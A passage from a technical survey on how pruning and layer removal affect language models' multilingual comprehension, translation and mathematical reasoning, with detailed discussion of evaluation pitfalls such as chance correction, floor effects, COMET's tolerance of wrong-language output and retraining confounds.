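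The gap between languages is harder to interpret because some of the Swahili failures may be correct answers in English. The passages and questions were in the tested language, but the instruction to answer in a few words was always in English. In Tamo and colleagues' experiment with a larger Qwen3 model, English instructions made the model reply in the right language much less often. The checking program counted a written answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so an English answer to a Swahili question would usually have been marked wrong. The token ranks don't rule out correct English answers, because the token ranked first could have been the start of one.

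The split also depends on the model. Pruning damaged writing more than recognition in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, but in the smaller Qwen3 models it damaged recognition at least as much as writing. Selecting the weights with balanced multilingual text instead of English text improved both scores but barely changed the gap between them.

### Allowing several attempts

If the correct answer has only dropped to third in the model's ranking, random sampling should sometimes produce it. Wen and colleagues gave the model ten attempts at each question. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

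The usual measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The measure suits open questions only, because on a four-option test enough random guesses will eventually hit the right letter.

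Layer removal seems to destroy more than weight pruning does. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed 30% of the layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave it 2,048 attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. It solved three of them at least once, while the intact model solved 29. With half the layers removed, its rate of solving a problem at least once in many attempts was 9.4% of the intact model's, averaged over mathematics and programming tests. The tasks were hard and the cuts were large, so a milder ablation might leave the model able to find more answers. But Wen and colleagues' finding that answers are usually demoted, not erased, does not extend to layer removal in general.

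Simple measures of the text, such as length and repetition, can improve while the model gets worse. When Song and Zheng increased the share of missing layers from 30% to 60%, the average response to the competition problems shrank from 7,806 tokens to 1,564, while the share of problems solved within 512 attempts fell from 5.6% to zero. Judged by length alone, the model would have seemed to reason more efficiently. In *ShortOPD* (2026), the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct repeated itself more as the number of missing layers rose to 12. Beyond about 13, repetition fell because the output had become too incoherent to form loops.

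### Correcting for guessing

A written test and a multiple-choice test have different lowest scores. A model that knows nothing gets about 0% on open questions but about 33% on a three-choice test. Chance-corrected retention is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps after ablation:

retention = (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

A fall in accuracy from 60% to 45% is a much larger loss on a three-choice test than on open questions. On open questions, where chance is close to zero, the model keeps 45/60, or 75%, of its above-chance accuracy. On a three-choice test, where chance is 33.3%, it keeps (45 − 33.3) / (60 − 33.3), or 44%.

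The correction changes the picture for the Mistral model that lost eight feed-forward parts:

| Test | Options | Intact | Damaged | Uncorrected retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 95% | 92% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 88% | 74% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 78.8 | 71.1 | 90% | 73% |
| NQ-Open | None | 27.9 | 2.0 | 7% | 7% |

Without the correction, the model seems to keep about nine tenths of its ability on all three multiple-choice tests, but the corrected scores show a loss of about a quarter on two of them. The gap between choosing answers and writing them narrows but remains very large. Wen and colleagues made a similar adjustment and still found a gap, with an average loss of 21% for written answers and 5% for likelihood scoring.

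### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a score is so close to its minimum that further damage cannot lower it much. Floor effects are especially misleading when languages start from different accuracies. Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 35% in Telugu on a four-choice test, and removing a layer reduces it to guessing in both languages, which gives a score of about 25%. English loses 55 points and Telugu loses 10. The layer looks far more important for English, although the model has lost all of its above-chance accuracy in both languages.

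Chance-corrected retention correctly gives 0% for both languages, but it doesn't make the Telugu score more precise. With 900 questions, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way, which is a small part of the 55-point range in English but nearly a third of the 10-point range in Telugu. A measured Telugu retention of 50% could therefore easily reflect a true retention of 20% or 80%.

In Wen and colleagues' tests with written answers, pruning lowered the model's score by 5.5 points in Swahili and only 1.0 in Telugu when the prompt included one worked example. But the intact model scored 57.0% in Swahili and 24.5% in Telugu, so the Telugu score had much less room to fall. As shares of the starting score, the losses were about 10% and 4%. Telugu still looks more robust, though by a smaller margin, and one point on 200 questions is only two answers.

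Removing too many layers lowers every score to about chance, which makes comparisons useless. When Su and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which layers to remove, every method left MMLU accuracy within 3 points of chance with 10 layers missing from Qwen3-1.7B or 13 from a Gemma model. The methods could have damaged the models to very different degrees and still produced these scores. A researcher can avoid this by removing fewer layers. If the intact model is close to guessing in one language, the researcher can also use easier questions in all languages. If neither helps, the test provides no useful information about that language.

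### Scoring translations

Most translation studies use automatic metrics that compare the model's translation with a human reference:

- **BLEU** measures how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises translations that are too short.
- **chrF++** compares short sequences of characters as well as single words and word pairs. It gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending, which helps in languages with many word forms.
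- **COMET** is a multilingual language model trained to predict human quality ratings from the source, the translation and the reference. It can reward a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested what happens when a translation is in the wrong language. They took one system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and exchanged them. The table gives the average COMET scores, where 1 is the top of the scale:

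| Text that COMET scored | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian translation | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentences in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty text | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

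A model that wrote only Russian when asked for Ukrainian would lose 0.025 points on COMET. If removing a late layer caused that failure, a researcher who looked only at COMET would probably conclude that the layer hardly mattered for translation.

BLEU and chrF++ have the opposite problem. They give text in the wrong language a score near zero, especially if it uses another script, so a perfect translation into the wrong language scores about as low as nonsense. Neither kind of metric alone can therefore show whether the model failed to preserve the meaning or used the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language-identification program and setting the COMET score to zero for any translation that is empty or in an unexpected language. This gives a fair overall score but still combines the two failures, so an ablation study should also report how many translations were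 in the requested language and how good those were. The quality figure needs some care, because the sentences that the damaged model still translates into the right language may be the easy ones.

The table also shows that COMET's practical floor is well above zero, since unrelated Russian sentences still score 0.463. If a damaged model's Russian score fell from 0.853 to 0.658, it would seem to keep 77% of its quality, but measured from that floor it would keep only 50%.

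COMET scores also depend on the software version. The same Chinese translations scored 0.911 with an old version and 0.862 with a newer one, so researchers should score the intact and damaged models with the same version. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that COMET is not sensitive enough to errors in numbers and names, so researchers should check for them separately if a damaged model makes such errors.

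### The minimum set of scores

A study that compares monolingual and cross-lingual losses should report the following for every language and translation direction, before and after ablation and on the same items:

- **Likelihood accuracy**, raw and chance-corrected, with the number of options, the way the prompt presents them and any correction for length.
- **Accuracy of written answers to the same questions**, counting a correct answer in any language as correct.
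- **The share of written answers and translations in the requested language**, along with the shares that are empty, repetitive or cut off by the length limit.
- **Translation quality** by COMET and by either chrF++ or BLEU, once for all outputs, with wrong-language and empty ones scored as zero, and once for outputs in the requested language only.
- **The number of items and a margin of error** for each loss and for the difference between the monolingual and cross-lingual losses.

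## What a collapse in translation shows

A translation score near zero can come from at least five different failures. Suppose that a researcher removes a layer, asks the model to translate "The red car is outside" into French, and no longer gets "La voiture rouge est dehors". The table gives an invented output for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Output | Ability that may have survived |
|---|---|---|
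| Task not recognised | It has been there since Monday. | Translating, if the model knew that it should |
| Source copied | The red car is outside. | Finding the source sentence in the prompt |
| Wrong language | Das rote Auto steht draußen. | Understanding the sentence and translating it |
| Meaning lost | Le chat dort dans la cuisine. | Writing French |
| Text degenerated | La la la la la la | Hard to tell |

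BLEU is close to zero for all five, so the score alone cannot show which ability the missing layer supported.

### Copying instead of translating

Copying is the most common error in *Copy First, Translate Later*, which follows a 24-layer model through its training on nine languages. At each stage, the researchers gave the model five translated words as examples and asked it to translate another. Early in training, up to 56.3% of its outputs were copies of either the word it had to translate or a word from the examples. By the end, it translated 32.1% of the words correctly.

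In some errors, the model copied the start of the source word and then completed it as a word in the right language with the wrong meaning. For example, when asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it copied the first token, "irr", and wrote "irréparable".

The researchers doubled or halved the strength of selected weights to see what drives copying. In the final model, doubling certain attention weights in layers 0–2 almost tripled both copying of the source word and copying from the examples. Halving them reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 points, mostly on words that are the same in both languages. In layers 6–9, both doubling and halving the selected weights made the model copy more from the examples. Since opposite changes to these layers can both increase copying, an increase after layer skipping would not show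 that the skipped layer normally prevents copying.

The same study shows that a model can translate badly even when some of its layers are already good enough for accurate translation. The researchers kept the first ten and last eight layers of the final model and replaced the six in between with versions from earlier in training. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. This shows that the middle layers were nearly ready by then, but the layers around them could not yet make full use of them.

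### Failing to recognise the task

A model can also score zero because it does not recognize from the prompt that it should translate. Sia and colleagues studied this in 2024 with GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B and two versions of LLaMA 7B, all now several generations old. The models translated between English and French after seeing five example translations, sometimes with an instruction. The prompt labeled each source sentence "Q:" and each translation "A:", which did not indicate the task.

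In their main intervention, the researchers hid the instruction and examples, but not the sentence to translate, from a chosen layer onwards. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights, so they hid a token by adding −∞ to its score, which made its weight zero. If they hid the context from layer 20 onwards, for example, only layers 1–19 could attend to it. If the model still translated well, the information about the task must have reached the other tokens' vectors before layer 20.

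As the researchers moved the starting layer up the stack, BLEU went through three phases:

- When they hid the context from an early layer, BLEU was close to zero.
- In the middle layers, hiding the context just one layer later could raise BLEU by more than 20 points.
- After that, hiding the context made little or no difference.

LLaMA stopped needing the context at around layer 18 of 32 when translating into French and layer 14 when translating into English. BLOOM stopped needing it at around layers 15–20 and GPT-Neo at around layer 25.

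Sia and colleagues also disabled attention in one layer at a time. LLaMA's French translations worsened most when the disabled layer was around 15–18. GPT-Neo's critical layers were around 10–15, and the model could fail to translate at all without attention in one of them. In both models, these were roughly the layers where hiding the context had produced the large jumps. Disabling attention in a layer made little difference from about layer 15 onward in GPT-Neo, layer 20 in LLaMA and layer 26 in BLOOM.

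Sia and colleagues call the late layers redundant, but this holds only for removing attention from one layer at a time. GPT-Neo could do without attention in any one layer after about layer 15, yet it did worse when the researchers hid the context from all layers from 15 onwards. Presumably, when one layer cannot attend to the examples, another can. Hiding the whole prompt, including the sentence to translate, gave even clearer evidence that the late layers' attention matters collectively, because GPT-Neo and LLaMA never matched their normal scores, however late the hiding began. The experiment did not remove the late layers' feed-forward parts.

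### Translation or tasks in general?

Hiding the context tests whether the model has identified the task, not whether it can translate. A model that can no longer access its examples might still be able to translate every word of the sentence into French. Disabling a layer's attention is harder to interpret because it cuts the layer off from both the examples and the source sentence. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in Chinese–English translation, some attention heads attend mostly to the source text and others to the words that indicate the task. Disabling a layer's attention disables any heads of either kind in that layer.

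Sia and colleagues tested only translation in the first version of their study, so their results cannot show that the critical layers are specific to translation. A monolingual control, such as English paraphrase examples in the same "Q:" and "A:" format, could have helped separate translation from task recognition. If hiding those examples had caused a collapse at the same layers, the layers would have been for recognising tasks in general.

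The conference version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* by Sia, Mueller and Duh, adds a task other than translation, in which models write a Python program from a description. StarCoder2, a model trained for programming, showed the same sharp jump, at layer 19 in its smaller version and layers 20–23 in its larger one. Llama 2 did poorly on this task and showed only a gradual rise. Sharp jumps are therefore not unique to translation. However, the clearest results on the two tasks came from different models, so the study does not establish that one model uses the same layers for both.

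Fine-tuning also supports the task recognition explanation. Without instructions or examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero because it continued the text in the source language. Sia and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights in one layer at a time, using at most 800 pairs of translated sentences. Training some early and middle layers led to good translations, while training late layers helped much less. So few sentences can hardly teach a model French, so the training probably showed the model that it should translate. The number of pairs still mattered, since 400 were not enough for translation into French, whichever layer was trained.

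Lasnier and colleagues supplied that signal without any training. They gave their Gemma model a sentence with no instruction or examples. During generation, they added the average outputs that the language heads (for the target language) and the translation heads (for the meaning) had produced on proper translation prompts. With about 1% of the heads from each set, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Using either set alone gave much worse results. "Recognising the task" therefore has at least two parts, and a model could lose either one.

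When the same team silenced the translation heads and asked for translations out of English, the model often repeated the source sentence, and its other attempts were poor. The model may repeat the source because it has lost the signal to do anything else with it. This is at least as likely as the explanation that the repetitions alone might suggest, which is that the heads suppress copying.

### Word order, language and meaning

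A translation can also fail in only one respect. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested whether a model chooses the word order, the language and the concept at different layers. In one example, Llama 3 8B had to translate "I saw the green car" into French. The prompt already included the French translation up to the article. French puts this adjective after the noun, so the next word was "voiture" (car). The researchers then replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from another run, in which the model was translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch. Dutch puts the adjective first, so the next word in that run was "rode" (red).

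The most likely next word changed with the layer they replaced:

| Layer replaced | Most likely next word | What came from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

The model had thus selected adjective-noun order before it selected Dutch as the output language. The logit lens gave a similar result. The English word that appeared in the middle layers was the noun when the target was French and the adjective when the target was German.

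The order was the same in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, but the effect on word order alone was small. In Llama 3, replacing the vector on these noun phrases raised the probability of the word that differed only in word order by at most 0.09, averaged over language pairs, compared with 0.55 for the word that differed in all three respects. In mGPT, a smaller multilingual model, the effect on word order alone was at most 0.02. The sentences were also short and artificial.

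If removing a layer damaged only the word order, BLEU would fall even though the vocabulary and language were right. In one study, replacing the vector at layer 17 of Llama 3's 32 layers was enough to switch the output language, which suggests that late layers aren't the only ones that affect it. Damaging a middle layer might therefore remove the information about which language to write, so that even intact late layers would produce the wrong one. This is still a prediction, because nobody removed a layer in that study.

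### What retraining can repair

Models with too much removed often fail to produce a usable translation at all. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed experts from GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before answering. Heavily pruned versions produced malformed output, got stuck in loops or never gave a final answer. The researchers scored all of these failures as zero. The translations that the models did complete could still be good, though they may have been translations of easier sentences.

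With 87.5% of its experts removed, the model failed in this way on every input. Martin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 10,000 translations that the intact model had written. Its average score on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET with a maximum of 1, rose to 0.871, compared with 0.942 for the intact model. Some of this gain may be new learning, but because the training was short, much of the ability to translate had probably survived the removal. The fine-tuned model came within 0.028 of the intact model on translation into English but remained 0.114 behind on translation out of English.

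Retraining can also make layers look less useful than they were. In *Iterative Layer Pruning for Efficient Translation Inference*, Moslem, Al Farouq and Kelleher (2025) removed layers greedily from Aya-Expanse-8B, a 32-layer multilingual model, using translation quality as the guide. Removing the first or last layer did substantial damage, while removing some others had little effect. They fine-tuned each pruned model on 100,000 Czech–German sentence pairs or about 83,000 English–Egyptian Arabic pairs.

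The table gives their COMET scores, on a scale where 100 corresponds to the 1 used earlier. The "extra data" column adds Czech–German translations written by a larger Aya model to the training text:

| Layers | Czech to German | Czech to German, extra data | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Egyptian Arabic, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (not fine-tuned) | 87.18 | – | 81.45 | 74.50 |
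| 24 | 85.70 | 86.50 | 85.74 | 76.86 |
| 20 | 83.95 | 85.19 | 84.50 | 74.95 |
| 16 | 79.39 | 81.39 | 82.10 | 68.70 |

Translation into Egyptian Arabic improved by 4.29 points after Moslem and colleagues removed a quarter of the model's layers and fine-tuned what remained. They did not fine-tune the intact model, so the comparison mixes the harm from losing layers with the benefit of training. They attribute the gain to the intact model's weak starting point in this language pair.

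The table lacks a 32-layer model with the same fine-tuning, so the published scores don't show how much removing eight layers changed performance. The loss would be 2.26 points if such a model scored 88, for instance, and zero if it scored 85.74.

The Arabic test also favoured the fine-tuned models. Moslem and colleagues made their training text by having GPT-4.1-Mini rewrite Standard Arabic translations in Egyptian Arabic, and they took the test sentences from the same collection. Fine-tuning could therefore teach the model to imitate GPT-4.1-Mini's style, or simply to write Egyptian rather than Standard Arabic. They also used the 500 test sentences to decide which layers to remove. The 16-layer model scored 0.65 points above the intact model on their test but 5.80 points below it on a separate public test.

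In the two Czech–German columns, the 24-layer model scored 1.48 points below the intact model after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.68 below with the extra data. The same layers were missing both times, so the apparent loss depends on the training, and neither figure measures what those layers contributed to the original model. The results do show that 24 layers are enough for a good Czech–German translator. The experiment did not test monolingual performance, so the missing layers could have been equally unimportant for writing German.

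### Does translation have its own machinery?

A model might have components that serve only translation, or it might use the same components as in other tasks to read one language and write another. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* argues for the second view with three kinds of evidence.

**Predicting translation scores.** If translation combines reading and writing, a model's ability in each language should predict how well it translates between them. The researchers measured ability l with exam questions in 18 languages and fitted

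BLEU(S→T) ≈ β₀ + β_S l_S + β_T l_T

where S is the source language and T the target language. This explained 73.9% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's scores and 51.0% in Aya-23-8B's. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages, β_ST l_S l_T, raised the Llama figure only to 74.1% and left the Aya figure unchanged. This is evidence against separate machinery for each language pair. It is much weaker evidence against machinery for translation as such, because a single translation mechanism shared by all pairs would not need the extra term either.

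The researchers disabled the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation into each target language. Compared with disabling ten random heads from the same layers, this reduced BLEU about twice as much and also weakened the model's preference for the correct answer to exam questions more.

The grammar results support the hypothesis less strongly. When the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, disabling the ten heads reduced Llama's average preference for the grammatical sentence by 0.092, compared with 0.069 for random heads. In Aya the reductions were 0.026 and 0.045, so disabling random heads had the larger effect. The evidence that translation heads also serve monolingual tasks therefore comes mainly from the exam questions.

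Even there, the replacement values could have caused part of the harm. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over translation prompts. If they inserted the same averages while the model was answering exam questions, they may have wrongly pushed it toward translating. Averages from random heads would carry less of that signal and so do less damage. Using averages taken over exam questions would avoid the problem.

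The study also contains some evidence of specialisation. The researchers estimated each head's contribution by comparing its output when the model had read the correct source sentence with its output when the model had read a different one. In Llama, the most important head had an average effect of 1.08 on translation, but only 0.14 when the model had to copy a sentence in the same language. This head does not simply help the model reproduce any sentence in its prompt, though copying requires less understanding than answering an exam question and may use other heads.

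The researchers fine-tuned Llama on Xhosa, a South African language that it translated poorly. They trained one version on monolingual texts, mostly in Xhosa, and another on paired Xhosa and English sentences. BLEU for Xhosa to English rose from 16.84 to 24.81 with monolingual texts and 24.88 with pairs. For a smaller Aya model, it rose from 23.46 to 26.64 with monolingual texts and 27.80 with pairs. Better knowledge of Xhosa was apparently enough to produce most of the gain.

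Translation from English into Xhosa gave a different result in Llama, where BLEU rose from 1.39 to 2.49 with separate texts and to 4.25 with pairs. In the smaller Aya, separate texts did slightly better than pairs. All of these scores are too low to provide much evidence about usable translation.

Martin and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite, that a translator can be extracted from a general model. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four per layer for each token. They had the model translate sample texts, measured how much weight the router gave each expert, and removed the least used ones. They kept more experts in layers where the router treated the target language and English most differently. Without retraining, removing half the experts lowered the average xCOMET score only from 0.942 to 0.930. Removing 69% lowered it to 0.859.

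Removing the most used experts did more harm than removing random ones. The method also worked for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were not in the sample texts, so the remaining experts are not tied to particular language pairs.

Martin and colleagues tested only translation. The pruned model might still be able to summarise a German article or answer questions in Japanese, in which case the remaining half of the experts would be general language experts rather than translation experts. The researchers themselves suggest that the pruned model keeps broader abilities, such as following instructions and writing fluently in the target language. They also left the attention layers untouched, which contain the heads described in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*.

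The two studies are therefore compatible. Translation may need only part of a model, and other tasks may need much of the same part. A good test would be to choose the experts using monolingual German and Japanese tasks, then measure translation between those languages and English. If the resulting model translated as well as Martin and colleagues' pruned GPT-OSS, there would be little reason to call either set of experts specialized for translation. Testing the pruned GPT-OSS on mathematics would not settle the question, because a loss there would show only that mathematics needs some experts that translation does not.

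## What a collapse in reasoning shows

Mathematics is the usual test of the middle stage, where the model solves the task according to the three-stage account. But a wrong answer to a word problem is as ambiguous as a failed translation, because the model may have misread the question, planned the wrong steps, calculated badly or written an answer in a form that the checking program couldn't read.

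Shrestha and colleagues tried to separate some of these failures in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, without retraining, and tested each damaged model on solving GSM8K mathematics problems, writing short Python programs and summarising articles in a sentence. When certain layers were removed, the mathematics and programming scores collapsed, while the summaries mostly stayed about as good as before.

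The critical layers (those whose removal alone causes a large drop in performance on a task) differed between models and between mathematics and programming. Removing other layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, had little effect.

### Lost arithmetic or broken text?

Damaged models often repeat themselves, and earlier researchers had attributed the mathematics losses to this. Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition at every layer. Repetition explained some failures, such as the one after the removal of Qwen's layer 2, but the text was still fluent near the sharpest mathematics losses in Qwen and Llama. At layer 24, Mistral produced rambling text after a valid answer, but its score did not drop.

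The fluent solutions contained arithmetic errors. In one problem, a man has 4 chickens, then eight times as many, and each lays 6 eggs a day. The damaged model correctly calculated that he has 32 chickens, but then wrote 32 × 6 = 364 (the correct answer is 192) and 364 × 7 = 2,448 (the correct answer is 2,548).

To test arithmetic without requiring a written solution, they gave the models 200 short prompts with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only the first token of each answer. This rules out errors caused by rambling, losing track of steps or leaving out the result. If the right digit is no longer the most likely token, the model has failed at the arithmetic or at reading a very simple question. In Llama, removing layers near the middle substantially lowered accuracy on this test, and these were roughly the same layers whose removal had lowered GSM8K scores.

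They also compared first-token answers with freely written ones, using a Qwen model without the seven layers that had the lowest Block Influence:

| Qwen2.5-7B | First token correct | Written answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After recovery training | 74% | 59% |

Having to write the answer lowered the score by 15 or 16 points at every stage. Removing the layers did not increase this drop, so nearly all of the resulting loss came from the arithmetic itself.

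In this test, the model has to combine three numbers in one pass through its layers, whereas in a written solution it can do one operation at a time. A model that fails the test might still be able to do the same calculation in written steps.

### How much of the loss is arithmetic?

Small losses in arithmetic accuracy can ruin a long solution. If a problem needs four calculations and each is right 96% of the time, all four are right 85% of the time. If each is right 74% of the time, all four are right only 30% of the time. Qwen's GSM8K scores were similar, at 89.4% intact and 29.4% after the recovery training in the table, which suggests, but does not prove, that arithmetic explains the whole collapse.

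An audit of the errors suggests otherwise. Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify 100 wrong solutions from the intact model and 100 from the recovered one. They point out that the number of reasoning errors hardly changed while calculation errors rose. But the recovered model made almost seven times as many errors in total. Multiplying the shares by each model's error rate gives a different picture:

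| Error | Share, intact | Share, recovered | Per 1,000 problems, intact | Per 1,000 problems, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 67% | 66% | 71 | 466 |
| Calculation only | 14% | 23% | 15 | 162 |
| Both | 1% | 5% | 1 | 35 |
| Right answer not recognised | 18% | 6% | 19 | 42 |

On this estimate, about two thirds of the additional failures involved only reasoning errors, and about a quarter involved only calculation errors. The samples are small and a model labelled the errors, but the damage clearly went well beyond arithmetic. The tested model had seven layers removed, so removing a single critical layer could still mainly affect calculation.

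### Unclosed brackets

Generated programs also help show what broke, because running them reveals why each one failed. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more bracket errors, such as closing a square bracket with a round one. Mistral sometimes wrote malformed markers around its code, which can make the testing software reject a program even if its logic is correct.

Shrestha and colleagues then tested the models on 200 Python expressions, each missing its final closing bracket, which could be round, square or curly. The intact Qwen supplied the right bracket 85% of the time. With seven layers removed, it was right 40% of the time, and recovery training raised that to 49.5%. Picking one of the three brackets at random would be right about a third of the time, so 40% may be little better than guessing.

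Bracket matching requires no mathematics and hardly any world knowledge. A layer that matters for both GSM8K and bracket matching may therefore support something more basic than reasoning, such as keeping exact track of earlier symbols. Summarization would depend much less on this ability, because a summary can still be adequate if a word is imprecise.

### What fine-tuning restores

Fine-tuning brought back part of the mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of each model's layers and then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K training problems. The intact version of each model wrote the solutions, eight per problem, which gave about 54,000 training examples. The table shows GSM8K accuracy on separate test problems:

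| Model | Layers removed | Before fine-tuning | Best score during fine-tuning | Intact | Training solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | – | 11.3% | 46.1% | 42.6% |

More than half of Mistral's training solutions were wrong, which may partly explain its poor recovery. This explanation is much weaker for Llama and Qwen. The intact models' scores are a fairer baseline than in Moslem and colleagues' translation experiment, since a model probably learns little from solutions it wrote itself.

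The remaining gap does not show that reasoning took place in the missing layers, because the shortened models had a quarter fewer layers for any computation, and 54,000 examples are very few compared with pre-training. The scores of 0.9% and 2.1% also do not show that the models had lost the ability, because two passes through a modest training set could hardly have taught them school mathematics from nothing.

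With ten times as much general instruction data for training, the Qwen model that had lost its seven lowest-influence layers kept 54% of its original GSM8K score instead of 33%, but it got worse at summaries and at one of the two programming tests. Minitron's developers had retrained it, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers, on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it still reached only 49% of the intact model's GSM8K score.

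The choice of layers also made a large difference. After the same recovery training, Qwen kept 15% of its GSM8K score without its last seven layers, 33% without the seven with the lowest Block Influence, and 59% without the seven that greedy removal chose using GSM8K itself.

One pair of results looks like the double dissociation that the three-stage account requires. Removing certain single layers from Llama hurt its mathematics but not its summaries. Removing its last two layers, followed by recovery training, had the opposite effect, and the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its summary score.

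The summary score depended heavily on the text used for retraining. Without the eight layers with the lowest Block Influence, Llama kept 7% of its summary score after retraining on a dataset's own answers and 75% after retraining on the intact model's answers to the same prompts. A low summary score after retraining may therefore be due more to the retraining than to the missing layers. A convincing double dissociation would require testing both removals without retraining.

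### Layers that stay critical after further training

Five of the same researchers had identified the layers critical for mathematics the year before. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) skipped single layers in four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

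Layer 23 was critical in the Qwen versions, and layers 15 and 18 were critical in most of the Llama versions. Removing them lowered accuracy by 60–80% on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set of problems. The pattern was similar at every difficulty level. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes which layers matter for mathematics and that later training refines this structure.

Their sample solutions again show a sound plan with wrong arithmetic. One problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly set up 120 ÷ 0.4 but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama wrote that 20 ÷ 8 is 4, and later that 480 ÷ 60 is 96. Two examples are weak evidence, but they are more consistent with the first-token results than with the idea that these layers plan the solution.

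They also disabled each half of the critical layers separately. At Llama's layer 18, nearly all the damage came from losing the feed-forward half. At Llama's layer 15 and Qwen's layer 23, both halves contributed.

They also tested recall of facts with TriviaQA, where no single layer was critical and the largest losses were 10–30%. The models wrote their answers in both tests, so this contrast avoids the difference in scoring that complicated Song and colleagues' comparison of retrieval with GSM8K. Answer length is still a problem, because the same slight loss of precision would do far more harm in mathematics, where every step must be right, than in trivia, where the right name only has to appear somewhere in the text.

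This is only a single dissociation, so mathematics may simply be the more fragile task. A double dissociation would require another layer whose removal harms trivia more, and mathematics less, than removing layer 23 does. Readers could check the published curves for such a layer.

### What skipping a layer does to later ones

Zhang and colleagues asked how much later layers depend on the skipped one, without using a task score. For a skipped layer s and a later layer l, they measured the relative change in the later layer's contribution:

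D(s, l) = |Δₗ − Δ̃ₗ| / |Δₗ|

where Δₗ is the contribution in the intact model and Δ̃ₗ the contribution after the skip. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) and adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so D is 0.6.

Skipping middle layers caused the largest disturbances, so later layers probably rely on them most. But a large disturbance doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, because the later layers' contributions could change without affecting the next token, or other layers could compensate.

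One experiment measured how removing attention heads affected accuracy. It first recorded how strongly each head responded as the model solved GSM8K math problems. Some heads, mostly in middle layers, carried information about the next step only in combination with other heads. Others carried information that several heads shared. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing the first kind lowered GSM8K accuracy fastest, removing random heads did less harm, and removing the second kind did the least. The experiment tested only mathematics, so it can't show that the harm was specific to reasoning.

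Another of their experiments bears more directly on shared representations. They wrote sequences that followed the same abstract pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A classifier trained on the layer contributions for one set of words could recognise the patterns in the other set, most accurately in the middle layers. The words were harder to identify at similar depths. The three-stage account predicts this result for two languages, but both sets of words were English.

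This literature uses "middle" loosely. Llama's critical layers 15 and 18 are near the centre of a 32-layer stack, but Qwen's layer 23, counting from 0, is the fifth from the end of 28. Its position alone is not enough to assign it to the output stage, since Tamo and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model kept different languages closely aligned until late in the stack.

### Do languages share the same weights for mathematics?

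All three sets of layer-skipping results come from English problems. If the middle layers solve problems in representations shared across languages, the same parts of the model should matter for mathematics in Hindi.

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for such sharing among individual weights. They gave three models GSM8K problems in English, German, French and Hindi, and scored each weight by its size times the strength of the input it received:

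S = |W| · ‖X‖

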